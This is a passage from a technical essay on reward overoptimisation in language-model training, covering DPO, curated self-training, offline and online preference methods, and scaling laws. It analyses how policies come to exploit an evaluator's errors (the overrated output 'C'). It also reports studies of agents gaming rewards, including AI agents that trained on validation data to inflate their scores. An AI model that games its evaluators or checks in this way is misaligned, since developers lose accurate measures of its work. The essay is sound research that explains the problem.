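The formula also assumes that the held-out examples come from the distribution the developer cares about. In supervised fine-tuning they do, because training doesn't change where the examples come from. In reinforcement learning, held-out outputs from the base policy stop being representative once the policy changes, so a test on them can miss almost all of the evaluator's error, as in the three-output example.

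Holding out prompts instead of outputs doesn't help, because the evaluator overrates C on new prompts too. A reliable check needs fresh outputs from the current policy and a judge of quality that doesn't share the evaluator's errors.

In an experiment that Lambert reproduces in his textbook, Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained the policy against one and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This kind of check can catch errors caused by chance features of one half of the data. But if the raters in both halves favoured long answers, both reward models would probably favour them too, and their scores would rise together without revealing the error.

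### Overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law

One can object to Lambert's distinction between overfitting and overoptimisation that the two are really the same thing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) describe overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The goal $G(\theta)$ is the model's performance on the whole data distribution, and the measure $M_S(\theta)$ is its average performance on a finite sample $S$. Training maximises the measure, and

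$$M_S(\theta) = G(\theta) + \xi(\theta)$$

has the same form as proxy reward equals true reward plus error.

The objection is correct, and it narrows the conclusion of the four-step argument. Training on a fixed dataset does exploit one kind of error, because gradient descent fits the accidents of the sample as well as its real patterns. But this error, $\xi$, comes from sampling. A fresh sample exposes it, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. With unlimited data it disappears, and the model matches $p$. The evaluator's error on C would remain even with unlimited prompts and outputs, and reinforcement learning would still converge on it.

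The two errors can also differ in their tails, which affect how much harm selection does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. They suggest that even a measure with a correlation of 0.99 may then be unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14%. For any one model, averaging over thousands of test examples makes the error nearly normal, so test scores mostly avoid this problem, but a reward model's errors may have thicker tails.

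### When developers reuse a test set

Even if no single training run contains a feedback loop, developers can add one by training a model, looking at its test score, changing the data mix or learning rate, and training again. The final model then depends on the test set, so the guarantee above no longer applies. The study of this problem is called *adaptive data analysis*.

In principle, scores alone can reveal a great deal about a test's answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions whose answers were set by coin flips, so that nobody can expect to score better than 50%. Without seeing the questions or the answer key, someone submits 1,000 random answer sheets and learns only the total score of each. They reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer to each question. The resulting sheet will score about 79% on this test, but the test-taker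 has learned nothing about the subject, and the same sheet will score about 50% on any new test of this kind.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, ran an attack of this type on four language-model benchmarks. Their submissions were random rules for sending each question to one of two models, and the final entry took a majority vote among them. The attack produced a false winner, an entry that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, in 48.5% of trials on average when the leaderboard showed only new record scores. The figure was 95.2% when the leaderboard showed task-by-task results for every entry that no earlier entry dominated. The attack used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

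Reports from ordinary use are more reassuring, though they don't all agree. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that in competitions on the website Kaggle, scores on the reused test set were often inflated compared with scores on a test set used once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* later compared these scores systematically across over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This later finding deserves more weight because the comparison was systematic.

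In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much choosing a model by its test score inflates that score. They trained 36,000 models in groups of 30, varying settings such as the learning rate within each group. From each group they picked one model by its validation score and one by its test score. Picking by test score inflated the result, but on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 the two methods gave the same test score in 48.3% of groups, nearly always because they had picked the same model. In 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark that they report in detail, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of architectures barely changed between the two methods.

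AI agents that do the tuning themselves behave similarly under normal conditions. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents improve models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds. Agents that saw only validation scores showed no visible overfitting. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, in several tasks with smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never touched. The agents had often trained on the validation examples.

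Bertran and colleagues also tested telling the agent only whether each new model beat the previous best. This feedback was enough to find equally good models, and it allows a guaranteed bound on the error. With at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of feedback up to the last improvement. The bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so with 5,000 validation examples it rises from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. Dwork and colleagues use the same principle in a "reusable holdout", which returns a deliberately noisy figure if a training result doesn't hold up, and otherwise only confirms the result.

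Limiting the feedback protects against sampling error but not against an evaluator that is consistently wrong. An evaluator that reported only which of two outputs scored higher would still put C above B every time. Developers who choose between fine-tuned models by a judge model's scores therefore favour whatever the judge overrates, even if each training run uses a fixed dataset. This selection pushes in the same direction as reinforcement learning but much more weakly, because a developer may compare 30 models, while a policy gets hundreds of scores per update.

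### Mistakes inherited from demonstrators

A fixed dataset protects a model only from errors that are absent from the data. If the people who wrote the examples produced C 20% of the time, a perfectly fitted model would too. If an evaluator had already filtered the examples, the model would inherit that evaluator's preferences.

Imitation learning is the study of how to copy an expert's behaviour from recorded examples. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove guarantees about how closely an imitator's performance approaches the expert's, where the "expert" can be any policy, good or bad. The loss function rewards copying the expert's errors as much as copying its skill. A held-out set won't reveal inherited errors either, because it contains the same errors in the same proportions.

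### Mistakes that compound

An imitator can also fail in a way its demonstrators never did. During training it always continues text that someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake can therefore put it in a situation the dataset doesn't cover, where further mistakes are more likely. The usual illustration is a self-driving car that drifts slightly out of its lane and was never shown how to get back.

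Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if an imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps in the situations its own actions lead to. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1% and the imitator gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It then makes about 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 368 in 1,000 steps. If one mistake didn't lead to others, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

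More recent theory is more encouraging. Supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation learning with the logarithmic loss. Foster and colleagues prove that with this loss, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy doesn't have to grow with the length of the task, provided that some policy available to the learner matches the expert exactly and the total reward for a task has a fixed range. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines the case where no available policy matches the data exactly. Errors can then build up. Enough computation could in principle prevent this, but efficient algorithms can do so only to a limited extent.

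An imitator trained on a fixed dataset can compound its own mistakes. This is a weakness of fixed datasets, but it differs from exploitation because no score steers the imitator towards outputs that an evaluator overrates. An evaluator would usually give the resulting muddled outputs a low score.

A model can learn to exploit an evaluator's errors only if the training data depends on the model and training favours outputs because they scored well. The standard remedy for compounding errors meets only the first condition. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) let the imitator act, record the situations it gets into, ask the expert what to do in each, add the answers to the dataset and retrain. The data now depends on the model, so the first step of the four-step argument fails. But the model still learns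 to copy the expert's actions, and it can't gain anything by steering towards situations in which the expert is wrong.

### A supervised loss as a restraint on exploitation

A supervised loss pulls a model towards the data regardless of the evaluator's scores, so developers can add it to other kinds of training as a restraint. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues explain its effect precisely, starting from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

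Comparisons leave many scores undetermined. Suppose that raters compared only A with B, and preferred B. A reward model that gives C a score of 3 fits those comparisons exactly as well as one that gives it 0. Liu and colleagues therefore judge each policy by a pessimistic reward model, chosen to fit the comparisons while giving the policy as little credit as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(y) - r(y_0)\big] - \lambda\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + L(r) \Big\}$$

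Here $L(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline such as the outputs that raters preferred. If a policy produces C, the minimisation can lower C's score without fitting the comparisons any worse, so the policy gains nothing by producing C. Lowering B's score relative to A's would contradict the raters and increase $L(r)$.

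This looks hard to compute, but it simplifies. Under certain conditions on the set of reward models, one can swap the maximum and the minimum. The best policy for a fixed reward model is then the tilted policy of the previous section, with strength $1/\beta$, and rearranging its formula gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ cancels the $\log Z$ terms. Apart from a constant, what remains to be minimised is

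$$\lambda\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y_0)\big] + L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss on the baseline outputs, and the second is the DPO loss. So adding a supervised loss to the DPO loss is equivalent to optimising against a pessimistically chosen reward model.

The three outputs show why the extra supervised term helps. For comparisons between A and B, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so it is the same for a policy that writes A 45% of the time, B 50% and C 5% as for one that writes A 0.9% of the time, B 1% and C 98.1%. The supervised loss on B is 0.69 for the first policy and 4.61 for the second. Liu and colleagues observe that changing DPO's KL coefficient only rescales the update from each comparison, whereas the supervised term changes the update's direction.

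In their experiments with two series of models of about 7 billion parameters, ordinary DPO steadily lowered the probability of the preferred answers in the training data, and the supervised term reduced that decline. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the models trained with the supervised term in 56% and 54% of comparisons. Each win rate is based on 150 comparisons and has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points, so the results are only weak evidence of better answers.

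The guarantee also depends on the data. The trained policy is guaranteed to come close to any policy whose outputs the comparisons cover well, with a gap that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. If the raters themselves had preferred C to B, the comparisons would support C's high score, pessimism would leave that score in place, and the supervised term would teach the model to write C.

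## Filtered data, offline preference training and replayed runs

Many training methods fall between imitating a fixed dataset and reinforcement learning on fresh outputs. We can better predict whether one of them will favour an evaluator's errors if we know who or what produced the outputs, who or what scored them, and whether the scores affect which outputs get scored next.

| Method | Who wrote the outputs | Who scored them | Do the scores shape later scored outputs? |
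|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's answers | People | Nobody | No |
| Fine-tuning once on a model's own best outputs | The model before training | The evaluator | No |
| Doing so repeatedly | The latest version of the model | The evaluator | Yes, once per round |
| Offline preference training | Usually other models or an earlier version | Raters or an evaluator | No |
| Replaying a recorded run | The model in the recorded run | The evaluator in that run | Only in the recorded run |
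| Reinforcement learning | The current policy | The evaluator | Yes, at every update |

The last column is a good guide to filtered data but a weaker one to offline preference training, which overoptimises even though it has no feedback loop.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own best outputs

A developer can sample several outputs per prompt, keep the highest-scoring one, and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the outputs kept. *Agent Q* (2024), which uses such methods as baselines, notes that they have no explicit KL penalty. Only the number of training rounds limits how far the policy moves.

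Take the policy from the earlier example, which writes the mediocre A 89.9% of the time, the good B 10% and the exploit C 0.1%, and keep the best of four outputs. About 0.4% of such samples contain a C, and C always wins, so it makes up 0.4% of the filtered dataset. A model that fits this dataset perfectly writes C four times as often as before. One round is still a good bargain, because B's share rises from 10% to 34%. The trouble comes when the developer samples from the new model, filters again and retrains:

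| Rounds | Equivalent best-of-n | Share of B | Share of C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.550 |
| 1 | 4 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 0.669 |
| 2 | 16 | 80.2% | 1.6% | 0.893 |
| 3 | 64 | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.937 |
| 4 | 256 | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0.774 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 35.9% | 64.1% | 0.359 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 0.017 |

The equivalent $n$ quadruples each round because, if each of four outputs is as good as the best of four earlier ones, the best of the four is as good as the best of sixteen earlier ones. Six rounds therefore select as strongly as best-of-4,096, although the developer has drawn only 24 outputs per prompt.

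Each round uses the supervised loss from the previous section, so within a round the pressure towards C fades once the model writes C as often as it appears in the data. But the next dataset contains more C, because it comes from the new model, which writes C more often. A supervised loss can therefore create the same pressure as reinforcement learning if an evaluator keeps selecting the data from the model's own outputs.

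Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version of this. In their model, someone picks one of $K$ outputs with a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)}$, which extends the Bradley–Terry rule to more than two options, and the next model trains only on the picks. As $K$ grows, one round of retraining approaches

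$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\,\frac{e^{\hat r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[e^{\hat r}\big]}$$

After $t$ rounds, an output's probability is proportional to its original probability times $e^{t\hat r(y)}$. This is the tilted policy with $\eta = t$, which is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1/t$. The earlier table of tilted policies therefore also describes repeated curation.

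Using fewer candidates slows this down. An output's share can grow at most $K$-fold in a round, and with $K=4$ the first round multiplies C's share by about 3.2 instead of 11. But Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop still converges to the highest-scoring outputs the original model could produce, in their original proportions, so in the example C's share approaches 100%.

This loop can arise unintentionally. Image generators such as Midjourney show users four pictures per prompt, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones users chose to enlarge. A model trained on such data learns the users' preferences without access to a reward function.

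Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on a small image generator. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and they used an image classifier's scores to choose 2,500 to keep. When the score was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. In a second experiment, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever of ten classes it thought most likely. That score wasn't tied to any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and over ten rounds the mix of classes became steadily less even.

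### Is all supervised fine-tuning reinforcement learning?

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection through the objectives. As *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) summarises their result, supervised fine-tuning optimises a loose lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The bound is easiest to derive for a filter that passes or fails each output. Let $a(y)$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the outputs. Since $z \ge 1+\log z$ for every positive $z$,

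$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[a] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,a(y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[a(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

The left-hand side is the policy's pass rate, which reinforcement learning would maximise. The only part of the right-hand side that depends on $\theta$ is the average of $a(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which is the supervised objective on the outputs that passed. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same, so both sides are equal and have the same gradient. The first step of filtered fine-tuning is therefore exactly a policy-gradient step with a pass/fail reward. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and sampling a new batch makes it tight again.

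*GFT* (2026) goes further and rewrites the gradient of any supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 if the policy's output exactly matches the example in the data and 0 otherwise, and each output is weighted by $1/\pi_\theta(y)$. Imitation still differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the dataset determines the reward, so an exploit that isn't in the data gets a reward of 0. The weight also cancels the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ that makes the probability of a common output grow faster in ordinary reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning creates pressure towards exploits only if an evaluator chose the examples.

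### Mixing in original data

Developers can weaken the loop by adding some data that the evaluator didn't select. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the original distribution stays bounded for any number of rounds if curated outputs make up less than $1/K$ of each round's training data. The threshold comes from the $K$-fold limit on growth. If curation can at most quadruple C's share but supplies only a fifth of the data, curated outputs contribute at most four fifths of C's previous share each round, and the original data adds a small fixed amount.

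The same limit holds for best-of-4 filtering. In the three-output example, C settles at about 0.4% with 20% filtered outputs and 80% samples from the original policy, and at about 46% with equal parts of each.

In the experiment that rewarded the classifier's confidence, Ferbach and colleagues found that mixing in real images kept the classes nearly even while the average score still rose. By contrast, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator when some curators were trying to mislead it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider users whose tastes change as they see more of a model's outputs. In their analysis, training only on curated outputs ends with a single output dominating, and the initial advantage determines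 which one. With enough reference data, the system instead settles into the same stable mixture wherever it started.

### Offline preference training overoptimises too

In offline preference training, the model learns from a fixed set of compared pairs, without having its own outputs scored. If overoptimisation came only from exploiting the evaluator, offline training should largely avoid it.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four datasets of paired responses, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. As in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a gold model stood in for human judgment. It had 11 billion parameters and relabelled every pair.

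From these relabelled pairs they trained policies of 770 million parameters in two ways. The offline version learned directly from the pairs. The online version first fitted a proxy preference model, also of 770 million parameters, to the same pairs. The policy then wrote two new responses to each prompt, the proxy picked a winner, and the policy learned from that comparison. Both versions used the loss of *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), a relative of DPO. For a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$, let

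$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

IPO minimises the squared difference between $\rho$ and a fixed margin, where $\rho$ is how much training has raised the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. The two versions used the same loss and differed only in the source of the responses.

Performance was the share of 2,048 prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a strong baseline's. In both versions, performance rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew. At equal KL divergence the online version generally did better, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two. Tuning can't explain the online version's advantage, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings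 for the offline version and only one for the online version.

The offline result is hard to reconcile with a simple contrast between the two kinds of training. Performance fell even though no evaluator scored the policy's outputs during training. The labels came from the same gold model that judged the results, so by the experiment's own standard, there were no label errors for the policy to learn either.

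The online version did show signs of exploiting the proxy. The proxy became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from the proxy's training pairs. It also slightly favoured responses in one position, even after Tang and colleagues randomised the order in training. Online training easily exploited this bias, so they had the proxy judge each pair in both orders.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in a purely offline setting. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct alignment algorithms (their name for DPO, IPO and similar methods) and seven values of the KL coefficient. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The smallest model declined soonest, and IPO was less prone to decline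 than the other two methods.

Under a weak KL constraint, the models did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, before any example was repeated, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline. A model's accuracy at ranking the winning response above the losing one was also a poor guide to the quality of its own summaries. Tang and colleagues found an even starker mismatch. Their offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies, which wrote better responses, stayed just below 50%.

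### How probability reaches outputs that are not in the data

$\rho$ can rise even when the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. In both studies, the winning responses in the dataset became less likely during offline training, so the lost probability must have gone to other responses.

Section 3 showed that the DPO loss on comparisons between A and B is the same whether the policy writes C 5% or 98.1% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues give a simpler case, in which one rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. The loss is lowest when training leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses unchanged. If they started out equally likely, a policy that writes each half the time minimises the loss, but so can a policy that puts almost all its probability on a third response that no rater has seen.

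The implicit KL restraint in these methods doesn't prevent this. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why by expanding the loss around $\rho = 0$, where training starts. For a general loss $f(\beta\rho)$,

$$f(\beta\rho) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

The second term rewards ranking the pairs correctly, and the third is meant to keep the policy close to the reference policy. The third term works as intended if the pairs come from the current policy, because the average gradient of $\rho^2$ is then proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference policy. With a fixed dataset of pairs, this proportionality holds only near the start of training.

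The restraint can fail badly. If a policy writes C half the time but keeps A and B in their original ratio of about nine to one, its KL divergence from the base policy is about 2.8 nats. But $\rho$ is zero for every comparison between A and B, so the third term imposes no penalty.

Training may not find such a policy even though the loss permits it. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in a small artificial task with a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

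Which responses gain probability depends on how the network generalises. If the preferred summaries tend to be longer, training can raise the probability of responses that are longer than any in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone was a better predictor of how a response's log-probability changed during training in the weakest models than in stronger ones. Correcting for length changed the shape of the decline but didn't prevent it.

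Offline and online training therefore go wrong in different ways. Suppose training has accidentally made C more common. Offline training on pairs of A and B doesn't respond to this drift, because C isn't in the data. Online training samples C and has the evaluator score it, which corrects the drift if the evaluator rightly gives C a low score but amplifies it if the evaluator overrates C. The proxy in Tang and colleagues' experiments was evidently accurate enough for the corrections to outweigh exploitation of its errors at most levels of KL divergence.

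### How far careful offline methods escape

Nguyen and colleagues try to recover some of the benefit of on-policy sampling without its cost. They multiply each pair's loss by an *importance weight*,

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

so that pairs which the current policy would be likely to write count for more. If the reference and current policies can write the same outputs, this makes the offline average an unbiased estimate of the online one. Such weights can vary enormously, so Nguyen and colleagues clip them, which adds some bias. They report less overoptimisation than with ordinary DPO and IPO, especially under weak KL restraint.

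In the three-output example, the weights would mainly slow training rather than steer the policy away from C. By the time the policy writes C 98.1% of the time, A is 100 times rarer than in the base policy and B is 10 times rarer. A pair of A and B then counts for a thousandth of its original weight, and training nearly stops. No weight on such pairs can provide a training signal that C is bad. That would require an estimate of how often the policy writes C, or a comparison that includes C.

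Other offline methods keep a policy close to the data, and these can work even with a very poor evaluator. Li, Misra and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning often produced safe and capable policies on standard benchmarks even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed. They attribute this to the methods' pessimism about actions the data doesn't cover well, and to how such datasets are usually collected. If the recorded behaviour is mostly sensible, a policy that stays close to it will be too. Online reinforcement learning lacks this protection and would maximise the reversed reward.

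Offline training never lets the policy exploit a live evaluator, but it avoids overoptimisation only if something keeps the policy near the data. A loss that depends only on the gap between the two responses in each preference pair doesn't keep it there by itself.

### Replaying a recorded run

Tang and colleagues also recorded every response and label from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. When they started from the same initial policy and kept the batches in their original order, the offline run made the same updates as the online one. Training statistics agreed to within about 0.1% for most of the run, then drifted apart because of small numerical differences in the hardware. Losing even one or two batches made the learning curves diverge sharply.

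The replayed policy learns from examples whose content doesn't depend on it, so the recording meets the definition of a fixed dataset. No evaluator scores anything the replayed policy writes. It still ends up with almost the same parameters as the online policy, and it learns from the dataset any exploits that the online policy found during the recorded run.

The order of the examples mattered. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the recording completely, training with the IPO loss did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset. Light shuffling did no harm. In the original order, each batch contains responses that the learner was likely to write at that point. After a full shuffle, many pairs contain responses that the learner almost never writes, and learning to rank those has little effect on what it does write.

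A supervised loss is much less sensitive to the order of the training data. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response in each pair, training on the shuffled recording matched the online run quite well. This makes sense because a supervised loss pulls the policy towards the recorded responses whatever the policy currently writes.

Exploits should therefore pass most easily from one model to another through ordinary fine-tuning on the first model's outputs. A new model that fits those outputs perfectly produces each exploit as often as the first model did, just as it would copy a human demonstrator's mistakes, even though no evaluator ever scored the new model. Tang and colleagues' shuffled experiments support this only indirectly, because they measured overall quality and didn't track individual exploits. This caution doesn't apply to the ordered replay,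 because two policies with nearly the same parameters behave in nearly the same way.

Training on pairs of responses passes on less. When Tang and colleagues took both responses in every pair from the final, high-performing online policy, offline IPO training improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the initial policy. Learning which of two excellent responses is better doesn't necessarily make a weak policy able to write either one.

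A developer therefore has to know how a fixed dataset was produced to know whether it is safe to imitate. Human-written answers, unfiltered samples from a base model and the final outputs of a long reinforcement learning run are all fixed by the time someone trains on them, but only the reinforcement learning outputs come from a search that favours an evaluator's errors.

### Why on-policy training often gives better models

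On-policy feedback can push a model towards its evaluator's errors, yet developers of the strongest models rely on it. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy et al. (2026) ask why it would help at all, since neither a reward model fitted to comparisons nor outputs sampled from the policy can add information about people's preferences beyond what the comparisons contain. They prove that, under idealised conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimising it leads to the same policies as direct offline training. The main conditions are that reward models and policies can represent the same set of scoring functions, and that both kinds of training find the exact optimum.

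In practice, the two-stage method performed better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested both methods on summarising Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for each. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post and trained on the two that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. For a model of 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate was 26.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 49.7% after offline DPO. A second offline pass raised it to 52.2%, while a round of online training after the first offline pass raised it to 59.3%, without any new human comparisons.

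Their explanation is that judging is often easier than writing. A network can learn a simple rule for recognising a good summary from fewer examples than it needs to learn how to write one. Offline training has to choose among all possible policies, whereas the two-stage method considers only those that are best according to some simple reward model, so it can learn a better policy from the same comparisons.

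If the explanation is right, online training's advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy et al. tested this with two-word summaries, where there is little writing to plan, and the win rate rose only from 21.9% to 23.2%. They also tried a score that counts words shared, in order, with a hidden reference summary. Judging by that score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online training brought no improvement, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 for offline DPO. Both results fit the explanation, and the paper also reports evidence against five rival explanations. But both tasks differ from normal summarisation in several ways, so the tests don't isolate the difficulty of judging as the cause.

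The KL penalty may give online methods a further advantage. Nguyen and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Song and colleagues, explain that an online method can sample the policy's current outputs and directly penalise its distance from the reference policy. An offline method learns only about outputs that its dataset covers. The policy above that writes C half the time would incur a penalty of $2.8\beta$ online, even if the evaluator's training data contained no C. An offline loss on pairs of A and B would apply no such penalty.

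This is consistent with the selection argument, because a moderate amount of on-policy training should improve a model whenever the evaluator is right about most of the outputs the policy produces, as happened at first in the three-output example. But the simplicity that makes a reward model easy to learn can also be a weakness, since a preference for longer answers is simple too.

### Offline training before online training

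Developers often train a model offline first and then online. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that a more cautious offline stage can make reward hacking worse in the online stage, even though the policy starts near outputs similar to the reward model's training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version online on maths problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward. Their measure of reward hacking, which adds up the periods when the proxy reward had grown more than the true reward, rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as $\beta$ increased.

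This is weak evidence, because three results would come out in ascending order one time in six by chance. The online stage also used a KL penalty that rose with $\beta$, so the experiment varied two things at once. The proposed mechanism has even less support. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that cautious training makes a policy's outputs less varied and so easier to push into the reward models' blind spots, but the measured variety was almost identical in all three versions, and they prove in an appendix that variety should increase with $\beta$.

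The measure is also fragile because it divides each reward by its starting value. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap between proxy and true reward reached about minus three million, probably because a starting value was close to zero. It is still unclear whether a cautious offline stage reduces or worsens later exploitation. Finding out would take repeated runs with the same online penalty throughout.

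## What experiments show about overoptimisation and which errors get exploited

Atari games are convenient for studying overoptimisation because the game score can serve as the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues trained a reward model alongside a game-playing agent, using up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of less than two seconds. In most of their experiments, a program with access to the game score made the comparisons in place of a person. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

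The second agent had a finished reward model from the first step, but it didn't do significantly better than the first agent in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Leike and colleagues present the result as a concrete example of an agent gaming its reward. The predicted reward rises as training goes on, while the game score collapses.

In most games, the frozen reward models' predictions matched the real rewards fairly well on the behaviour of the agents they had trained alongside. But a new agent starting from scratch can do things that none of the comparisons covered, which is probably where the loopholes were.

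This experiment isolates the effect of freezing the reward model, but not the effect of feedback on an agent's own behaviour, because both agents received such feedback. Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents purely by imitating a human player, and in Private Eye imitation beat learning from preferences. But even agents that learn from the real score struggle to beat imitation in that game, so this result is weak evidence about exploitation.

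### How true reward rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the same kind of decline in language models and fitted a curve to it. The researchers started with GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers to instructions. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

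Under both methods, gold reward rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's gold reward to zero. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ describes the gain from optimisation, and $\beta$ describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces that gain. Both values differ between the two methods. The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted, so these formulas describe the data without explaining it. The second formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

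The best-of-n formula held well beyond the range of data used to choose it. The researchers chose it using samples of up to $n = 1{,}000$, where the KL divergence is about 5.9 nats, and then used it to predict the results for up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the divergence is about 10.0 nats.

To find where gold reward peaks, set the derivative of each formula to zero. For best-of-n this gives

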